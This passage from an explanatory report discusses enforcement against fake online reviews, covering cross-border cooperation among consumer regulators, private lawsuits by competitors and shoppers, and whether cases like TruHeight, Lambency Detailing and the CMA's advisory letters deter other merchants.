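Regulators need each other's help when the merchant, the broker and the shoppers are in different countries, and some arrangements for this exist. The US SAFE WEB Act lets the FTC share evidence with foreign agencies and investigate on their behalf, and EU authorities have a network for joint action. The International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network (ICPEN) connects agencies around the world.

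There is little sign of consumer agencies cooperating across borders against fake reviews. ICPEN, their international network, republished Singapore's announcement as *CCCS Takes Action Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025). That tells other agencies how the scheme worked, but a car-polishing firm with local customers didn't need a joint investigation. A better test of cooperation would be a case against a review broker with clients in several countries. If CCCS found that one of Reputifly's clients sold mainly to Australians, Australian law would allow a penalty that Singapore's doesn't.

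Private claims could add to the regulators' cases, and competitors are the most promising claimants. The Toronto computer seller knows his market and would notice a sudden burst of praise for a rival. In the United States, such a seller could sue under the Lanham Act and ask for the rival's profits. But if the rival gained $20,000, suing would probably cost more than the seller could recover, and courts make the loser pay the winner's legal fees only in exceptional cases. The Toronto owner wanted Google to crack down and wouldn't let CP24 name his business, which suggests that he might not want to sue.

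Shoppers are in a weaker position. If 1,300 people each paid $30 for the kettle, they spent $39,000 in total, and a merchant could argue that a mediocre kettle is still worth most of its price. Class actions work better against a national brand with a million buyers. In Germany, competitors and consumer associations can sue for an injunction without proving a loss, which makes small cases easier to bring. An injunction doesn't take away the $20,000, but violating it can be expensive.

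### Whether a few cases change many firms

Regulators never expect to catch every offender. Tax authorities audit few people, and most taxpayers still file honest returns. By the same argument, merchants stop when they or their lawyers read about TruHeight, without calculating the 0.2% chance of being caught.

Some evidence supports this. Of the 54 British firms that received the CMA's advisory letters, 90% made changes, at almost no cost to the regulator. TruHeight may be another example. Its joint chief executive, Eden Stelmach, said in April 2026 that the company had fixed its review practices "about eighteen months ago", according to NutraIngredients' *FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims* (2026). That would be around October 2024, when the FTC's rule took effect and more than a year before the agency publicly enforced it. But Stelmach had an interest in saying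 so, and the company may already have known that the FTC was investigating. The FTC says the staff-written reviews stayed up until at least November.

Lawyers noticed the first cases. *Seeing Stars*, a May 2026 article in the National Law Review, describes waiting since late 2024 for the FTC to use its rule and welcomes readers to "the Age of Enforcement". Articles like this reach companies that employ lawyers, and those companies are the most likely to change their practices.

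Singapore's experience is less encouraging. CCCS announced its warning to Loft in June 2024, but Lambency Detailing was still using its customers' details for fake reviews in late 2024 and January 2025. CCCS announced the Lambency case in July 2025, but in September 2026 CNA was still finding businesses that had commissioned fake reviews. Neither case involved a fine, so they show only that publicity and promises didn't end the trade in fake reviews.

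The risk of losing customers may deter businesses that regulators don't. A George Mason University study suggests that fake positive reviews can damage a business's reputation and consumers' trust in it, according to Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026). But customers first have to find out, usually from a regulator, a journalist or a platform's warning.

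A large British fine would allow a better test of whether a few cases can deter many merchants. If the CMA fined Dignity or Pasta Evangelists, researchers could compare British and Irish businesses on Trustpilot before and after the announcement, much as Lerman and colleagues compared unverified and verified reviews. If the fine deterred British merchants, bursts of unverified five-star reviews should become rarer in Britain than in Ireland. Researchers would need Trustpilot's data on removed reviews as well as published ones, because otherwise they could not distinguish a stricter filter from more honest merchants.
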